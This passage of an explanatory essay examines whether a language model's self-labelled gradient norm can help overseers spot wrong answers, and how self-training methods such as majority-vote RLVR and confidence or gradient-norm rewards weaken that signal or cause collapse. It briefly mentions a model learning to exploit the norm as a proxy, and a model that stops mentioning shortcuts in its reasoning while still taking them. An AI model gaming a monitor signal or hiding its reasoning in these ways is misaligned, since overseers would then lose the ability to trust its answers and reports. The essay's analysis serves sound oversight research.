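The threshold may also stop working when the company updates its model. Rescaling a network's layers can change the gradient norms without changing any answer. Grünefeld and colleagues found that a detector applied to a new model sometimes ranked correct answers as more doubtful than wrong ones.

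An overseer might also trust the norm to find errors because the norm is good at finding unfamiliar questions. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, and the model gets 15% of those wrong but only 5% of the familiar ones. A detector that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1 for novelty but only 0.64 for errors. If the model were wrong equally often on both groups, the AUROC for errors would be 0.5.

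A signal that predicts errors on average may still be a poor basis for judging a single answer. On TruthfulQA, Grünefeld and colleagues' best estimate had a mean AUROC of 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across models and resampled questions. They conclude that performance currently varies too much to rely on their estimates for individual predictions.

### A worked example

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. It is mostly guessing in 60 of the errors, and the other 40 are popular misconceptions to which it gives a probability of at least 0.95. With a feature length of 2 and a single competing answer, the norm of the final-layer gradient is 0.57 at a probability of 0.8, and at most 0.14 at a probability of 0.95 or more. If the overseer flags every answer with a norm above 0.57, it will miss all 40 misconceptions.

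| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Wrong, mostly guesses | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong, confident misconceptions | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| All answers | 144 | 856 | 1,000 |

The threshold catches 54 of the 100 errors, which lowers the error rate among released answers from 10% to 5.4%. If we record only whether each norm is above or below the threshold and count ties as half, the AUROC is 0.72. For the misconceptions alone it is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, because some correct answers have norms above the threshold and none of the misconceptions do.

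Checking 144 answers at random would have found only about 14 errors, but about 6 of them would have been misconceptions. With the threshold, the overseer finds many more errors but no misconceptions. The share of misconceptions rises from 40% of the original errors to 87% of the errors that the overseer releases.

A stricter threshold might not help. If right and wrong answers in the released group have similar norms, flagging half of that group would add 428 checks and find about 23 more errors, the same as checking 428 of those answers at random.

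The remaining errors are also the most persuasive. The model gives the same answer when asked again, and a second model trained on similar text may give it too. A search for the training documents behind the answer may find plenty of support, and a human reviewer may believe the same thing. These results and the small gradient norm can all come from the same popular mistake, even though they look like independent confirmations to an overseer.

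### How training shrinks the gradient

The gradient norm becomes a less trustworthy signal for overseers if developers train the model in a way that shrinks the norm. Two popular methods of training without correct answers do this, although neither uses it as the training target.

One method samples several answers to a problem, takes a vote, and rewards the answers that match the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to the probabilities. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best possible response to one round of rewards is to change it to

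$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real training step moves only part of the way, but in the same direction.

Sydney wins the vote on the question about Australia's capital. The table shows what happens if each round doubles Sydney's odds and the feature length stays at 2.

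| Rounds | Probability of Sydney | Probability of Canberra | Norm with Sydney as the label | Norm with Canberra as the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.80 |

The self-labelled norm falls by more than 95% while the true-label norm grows. If the model had started with a probability of 0.7 on Canberra and 0.2 on Sydney, the self-labelled norms would have been the same, but training would have made the correct answer more likely. He et al. prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and its probability rises at every step, that probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

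The other method lowers the entropy of the model's predictions. The derivative of the entropy $H$ with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H),$$

which is −0.31 for Sydney, 0.16 for Canberra and 0.15 for Melbourne. A step that reduces the entropy therefore raises Sydney's logit and lowers the other two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that three common rewards for confidence all reduce entropy, two of them under simplifying assumptions about the model.

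### Gains from self-supplied labels

Training on a model's own judgements can still produce large improvements. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied majority-vote training to test questions without using their answers. They drew 64 samples per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

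At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how widely the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose ten samples contain the right answer once, one wrong answer three times, and six other wrong answers once each. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer, so the three samples that match it are wrongly rewarded, and the right answer wrongly gets nothing. The other six correctly get nothing, so 60% of the rewards are accurate. This figure makes the rewards look more useful than they are, because the only answers that training encourages here are wrong.

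*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on separate training problems. At its best, the same 7-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its accuracy on competitions it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with correct answers.

Some of the early gains in such experiments come from better formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for confident predictions, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in 20 steps. When they counted correct answers regardless of format, they found 291 before training, 289 after 20 steps and 235 after 40. The score rose in the first 20 steps because the number of badly formatted answers fell from 67 to 3, not because the model had become better at solving the problems.

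### Collapses

Results often get worse as this kind of training continues. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for three of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained with the same reward.

| Model | Before training | Step 20 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The mathematics model was still improving at step 80. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its stronger knowledge of the subject prevented a decline. They attribute the weaker models' declines to overconfidence, because those models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait" and settled on an answer too early.

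Shafayat and colleagues saw a sharper collapse when they trained on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while agreement among the model's answers to the same problem jumped. By step 1,200 the model was producing incoherent text and answering 1 to every problem, which maximizes a reward for consistency. The self-labelled gradient for the final-answer token would then be close to zero on every problem. The incoherent text could still make the gradient of the whole response large, so an overseer might notice the collapse or miss it, depending on which tokens the gradient covers.

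He et al. found the same rise and fall with five different rewards. Their most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but did not prevent it. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a reward for confidence. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training mostly made the model's existing top answer more probable.

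Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong. After about 100 steps, none of the majority votes were correct, yet the model had improved on two competitions outside the training set. A model can therefore improve elsewhere while becoming more certain of specific false answers. An overseer who knew about the improvement would have good reason to trust the model more, and the gradient norms on those 32 answers would probably have looked reassuring.

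Developers can try to prevent collapse by adding an exploration term, which keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove for an idealized model that a term that treats all answers alike can't change their order. With three possible answers, a reward for agreement and an exploration strength of 0.2, the initially most probable answer settles at a probability of about 0.84, whether it is true or false. When they trained a language model on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered the accuracy of a single sampled answer.

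### Rewarding a small norm directly

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, trained models using the self-labelled gradient norm as the reward signal. Their method samples eight answers to each problem, ranks them by norm and gives the highest reward to the answer with the smallest norm. Over the period they tested, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 69.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 48.3% to 59.1% for one with 3 billion. Training on correct answers gave 67.1% for the larger model and 59.2% for the smaller.

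Formatting may explain part of the larger model's gain. Before training, it scored 43.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while the smaller model scored 67.9%. The larger model is unlikely to have been that much worse at arithmetic.

The reward depended heavily on a correction for length. When Wen and colleagues averaged the loss over an answer's tokens, the gradient norm was about 180 for answers of 250 tokens and 90 for answers of 1,000. They therefore multiplied the norm by the square root of the length. Without this correction, the smaller model's answers grew longer and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.9% to 0.08%, while the larger model's accuracy fell by about one point.

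Wen and colleagues also checked whether small norms continued to indicate correct answers during training. After 10 training steps, the smaller model's lowest-norm answers were right 70.5% of the time and its highest-norm answers 52.7% of the time. After 20 steps, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%. The lowest-norm answers were still right more often, but the gap had halved. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model's rising accuracy. Whatever the cause, the norm would have been less useful to an overseer choosing between answers at step 20 than at step 10. Their longest reported run was 198 steps, well short of the 1,000 or so at which He and colleagues' most stable runs collapsed. Wen and colleagues also warn that the norm is only a proxy, which a model could learn to exploit.

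A similar problem could arise if developers penalized a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, because it might stop mentioning them but still take them.

### The case for using the signal

Despite these problems, someone with limited time could reasonably use the norm to decide what to check first, as long as they don't treat the remaining answers as verified. In the worked example, checking the flagged answers finds 54 errors, nearly four times as many as checking the same number at random.

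The norm is also quick to compute, since it takes only one backward pass. Grünefeld and colleagues found it 46 to 107 times faster than methods that sample several answers, so an overseer could compute it for every answer.

The gradient norm may also catch errors that other checks miss. Its rank correlation with P(True), the model's own judgement of whether its answer is correct, was only about −0.2 on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The negative sign is expected, since a high norm should go with a low P(True). Two signals that overlap this little can be more useful together than either is alone. But random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with P(True), and the norm alone predicted correctness only slightly better than chance in these tests. The case for combining the two signals depends on whether adding the norm to P(True) improves predictions on answers marked for correctness.

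### Checks that bring truth back in

None of these uses is safe without some information from outside the model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no formal framework yet exists for deciding when self-generated labels are reliable. In the meantime, an overseer can make five practical checks.

1. Compare the norm with the plain likelihood of the answer. In the worked example, a rule that flags every answer with a probability below 0.8 would select the same 144 answers without computing a gradient. The norm is worth using only if it finds errors that the likelihood misses.

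2. Have people mark a random sample of answers, including those with small norms. If 60 released answers all turn out to be correct, the error rate among released answers could still plausibly be as high as 5%. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row.

3. Add known misconceptions to the test and report the results for them separately. A random sample of 100 answers from the worked example would contain only about four, too few to show that the threshold misses them all. Facts that changed after training belong in this test as well, and so do true but unusual answers, which can reveal false alarms.

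4. Test the detector on a model that played no part in choosing the threshold or deciding whether a large norm indicates an error. Repeat the test after every update to the model.

5. Keep the signal out of training, and don't use it to choose between versions of a model, since that also favours versions with small norms. Developers who do train on self-supplied labels need correct answers to tell them when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their training problems for this purpose, and stopping at the best score on those problems kept accuracy close to its peak on other tests. Outside tools can also correct the labels themselves. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking answers with a tool can overturn it.
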